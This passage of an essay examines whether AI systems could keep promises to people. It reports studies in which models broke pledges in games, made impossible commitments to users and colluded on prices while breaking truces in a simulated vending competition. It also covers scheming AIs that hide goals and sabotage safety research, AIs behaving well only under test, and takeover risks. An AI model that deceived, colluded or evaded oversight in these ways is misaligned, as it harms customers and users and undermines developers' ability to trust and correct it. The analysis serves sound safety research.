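In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a chance to break a promise without penalty. The researchers wrote the promise, told the model it had made it publicly, and asked for its actual move. The models departed from the promise in 56.6 per cent of cases, ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these departures were harmless or even generous. When models could profit at the group's expense, they did so 38.4 per cent of the time.

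In one of the games, players chose how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pool. GPT-5 departed from 83 per cent of its announcements, the rate we would expect if it broke every pledge above zero. Qwen3-30B broke none, while Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, broke as many as GPT-5. The smaller model often missed chances in other games to gain without harming anyone, so it may have been worse at identifying when breaking a pledge would benefit it, rather than more honest.

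*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also found that agents often failed to act morally when doing so would lower their payoff, even in games where the moral issue was explicit.

None of this is a reliable guide to how a superintelligence would behave. The two promise-breaking studies and the catering test told the models to maximise their own payoff, so a model may have treated bluffing as part of a game, and no real person stood to lose anything. Newer models have already replaced most of those tested, and developers may get better at training models to be honest. But more capable models may also be better at judging when they can cheat safely, as the comparison between the two Qwen models suggests. The catering test also showed how much one extra instruction can change a model's behaviour, so a norm that depends on instructions could end when somebody changes them.

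A norm that comes from training may not last either. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider how the United States could reassure its rivals if it alone had very powerful AI. They note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests. A superintelligence in charge of its own training could do the same, although one that genuinely valued keeping promises would have a reason to preserve that value.

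### Other AIs as an audience

Outsiders restrain a victor only if they are likely to discover a breach, care about it and can harm the victor in response. Other AIs might be very good at discovering breaches. Hammond and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could confirm which model somebody is running, or what it has done, without exposing private data. Other AIs could in principle also test an agent in advance to see how it would behave, or read its code as FairBot does, though code-reading has not yet found practical use.

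It is less clear that other AIs would care about promises to people. They might punish an AI that cheated one of them but ignore one that cheated a human, much as European powers respected one another's borders in Africa while taking Africans' land. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives some reason to worry about unequal relationships, because it found that AI agents performed poorly in a bargaining task when the two sides were in different positions. It also tests whether contracts the agents negotiate themselves could help.

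AIs that keep their promises to one another could also harm people. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models emailed each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. Customers would presumably have paid more if the models had kept these agreements.

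The audience must also be strong enough to hurt the AI. Patell and Guest warn that a country with overwhelming AI might outgrow the international system and stop worrying about how other states treated it. Rival superintelligences would be harder to ignore, but they too could do little to an AI that pulled far enough ahead.

### Copies, successors and owners

A promise from one copy of a model may not bind the others, which share its weights but may know nothing about an agreement made in another conversation. AI models also make promises they cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests, such as for a reminder the next morning or a call back from staff. Without any tools or information about their situation, four small open-weight models promised something impossible, or falsely claimed to have done it, in 45.9 per cent of replies. GPT-6.1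 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent.

Tang and colleagues cite the principle that one agent cannot directly commit another. A chatbot that promises a call from a colleague but cannot contact one makes the same mistake Castaños made at Bailén, when he promised a voyage across a sea he did not control.

A developer could give every copy the same commitment by putting it in the model specification, the document that describes how its models should behave, and training them to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest including a commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty, along with a public procedure for changing the text. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and the developer, or a government that took control of it, could rewrite the specification. People who rely on an AI's promise therefore need to know who can overrule it, which the garrisons at Naples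 found out only after they had agreed to surrender.

AIs already help build their successors, so even a perfectly reliable model might help create one that ignored the promise. Patell and Guest consider a chain of guarantees in which each system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same restriction. They think this would be extremely difficult and risky, since it would mean deliberately making AIs resist changes to their goals. If the original promise contained a mistake, people might be unable to correct it.

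### Promises that become harder to keep

Patell and Guest describe two ways a promise of restraint can lose its force over time. In a "power shift", the party that made the promise becomes so strong that penalties which once mattered look trivial. In a "type shift", the party's intentions change. A country's intentions might change when new leaders take over or when power changes the existing ones. An AI's intentions could change through further training, or because it thought more about its goals and reached different conclusions.

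A promise can also become harder to keep because the AI finds new uses for what it promised to leave alone. Suppose an AI agrees not to use a stretch of desert worth 10 units to it, and would lose a deposit of 200 units if it broke the agreement. If the desert's value to the AI doubles every year, it will be worth 320 units after five years, and the deposit will no longer protect it. The Black Hills similarly became more valuable to the United States once miners found gold there.

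The safest promises would therefore concern things whose value to the AI was unlikely to grow much, or would carry a penalty for breaking them that grew at least as fast as that value. Such things are hard to identify in advance because nobody knows what a superintelligence would discover, and land, energy and raw materials have many possible uses. A promise to preserve historical records or works of art might remain easy to keep for longer, but it would do little to help people survive.

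### What people could arrange while they have leverage

While people can still shut down an AI or refuse to build a stronger one, they can demand more than a promise from it. But many gestures that seem to show restraint would not be good evidence of it. Patell and Guest show that a large upfront payment does not distinguish a restrained country from an aggressive one, because an aggressive country would gladly pay to avoid an attack while it was still growing stronger.

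Suppose breaking a promise would eventually gain the stronger side 1,000 units. If it spends 200 now and can never get it back, breaking the promise later will still leave it 1,000 better off than keeping it. If it instead puts 200 in escrow, where a third party returns the money only if the promise is kept, breaking the promise gains it 800. The deposit has to be larger than 1,000 for keeping the promise to leave it better off.

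Escrow also has practical problems. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the stronger side can wait until then and break its word the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips instead. A country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke the agreement. An AI could similarly depend on data centres that people controlled, but this would work only while it needed those particular machines and could not capture them before anyone reacted.

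Patell and Guest also discuss two kinds of automatic safeguard:

- *Active shields* are weapons that work only in defence. A weapon that cannot operate outside a certain area is easier to design than one that must judge who attacked first, since either side might try to deceive it.
- *Automatic degradation* would disable important assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres, if sensors detected a first strike. A false alarm could do great damage.

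Either safeguard would fail if the stronger side secretly built unrestricted weapons or AIs, so the weaker side would need to verify that the systems it knew about were safe and that no others existed. Both are hard to verify, and would be harder still for people checking the work of an AI that understood the safeguards better than they did.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage or would want to use it to threaten their survival. Several imperfect measures might then be enough to keep those rivals from starting a preventive war. Rivals might also need protection only until they caught up. People facing a superintelligence are less likely to catch up, so a temporary guarantee would help mainly if they used the time to build something more lasting.

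Making AIs too good at binding themselves is also dangerous. Hammond and colleagues call this ability "dual-use" because an agent that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. Their example is the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They recommend limiting the kinds of commitment AIs can make and keeping people involved in the most dangerous decisions. But human involvement may weaken an AI's commitments, since a person who can cancel a threat, by mistake or under pressure, can also cancel a promise.

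### Promises from people to AIs

People are currently the stronger side. Developers can retrain, replace or delete their models, and an AI cannot go to court to enforce an agreement. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers what developers might offer an AI that secretly had its own goals but less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI would expect a more capable model, perhaps with different goals, to replace it soon, so it might prefer a deal.

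The AI would reveal its hidden goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security weaknesses it knew about. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could spend some of the money on harmless things once people had checked part of its work. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

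Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is that the AI may not be able to trust people. An AI that admits to having hidden goals has given up its best protection, and by default it will forget the negotiation while the company remembers everything. It may also suspect that the offer is fake, since developers sometimes train models on invented facts. Redwood Research recommends paying promptly whenever an AI can show an immediate improvement, and promising compensation for what it reveals during negotiations.

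Reputation could bind developers better than it would bind a superintelligence, because developers will probably want later models to cooperate, and those models may learn from their training data how people treated earlier ones. Some people also care about AI welfare for its own sake. But a company's negotiators may not be able to bind its future owners or the government. The foundation would help, because the AI would not have to rely on the company alone. A legislature could still seize the money, much as Parliament overrode the commissioners who had ruled for Stawell.

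The long delay before full payment is another weakness, since the people who owed the money might by then have little use for the AI. Khurshah was treated well only until he had delivered his castles. Paying in instalments would reduce the risk on both sides and give the AI a continuing interest in people staying in control, since it could expect the rest of its payment only if they did.

Redwood Research proposes these deals for early AIs and is less confident about deals with stronger ones. A powerful AI that always wanted more resources might ignore the offer and try to take over, unless people promised it something enormous. Deals with weak AIs could help people avoid building such an AI, or give them warning of it, but would not oblige that AI to treat people well.

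### Differences from human victors

In some ways a superintelligence could be more dangerous than any human victor. Conquerors needed soldiers, taxpayers and farmers, and had to worry about rivals, revolts and the next war. Even Austria, after crushing the Hungarian revolt, wanted the men of Komárom alive for its own regiments. Victors also misjudged how helpless their enemies were, as Rome did at Carthage. A superintelligence might need no human labour and leave people no means of recovering.

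In other ways an AI could be more reliable than a human victor. People can shape an AI before it becomes powerful, whereas a besieged garrison had no influence over how the enemy general was raised. They can also place it in thousands of simulated situations where it would gain by breaking its terms, although a capable AI might recognise the tests and behave well only in them. An AI also need not hate its opponents or want revenge for dead comrades, motives that probably contributed to the killings at Acre and Port Arthur.

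An AI might also have better control over those acting for it. Montcalm could not restrain his allies at Fort William Henry, but copies of one model might all carry out the same promise. An AI also would not have to grow old and leave its promises to an heir, as Henry IV left the Edict of Nantes to his successors. But identical copies might all decide to break a promise together. When President Johnson wanted to prosecute Lee, Grant objected because he had given his word. If copies of the same AI held every office in a government, there might be nobody with a different view to object.
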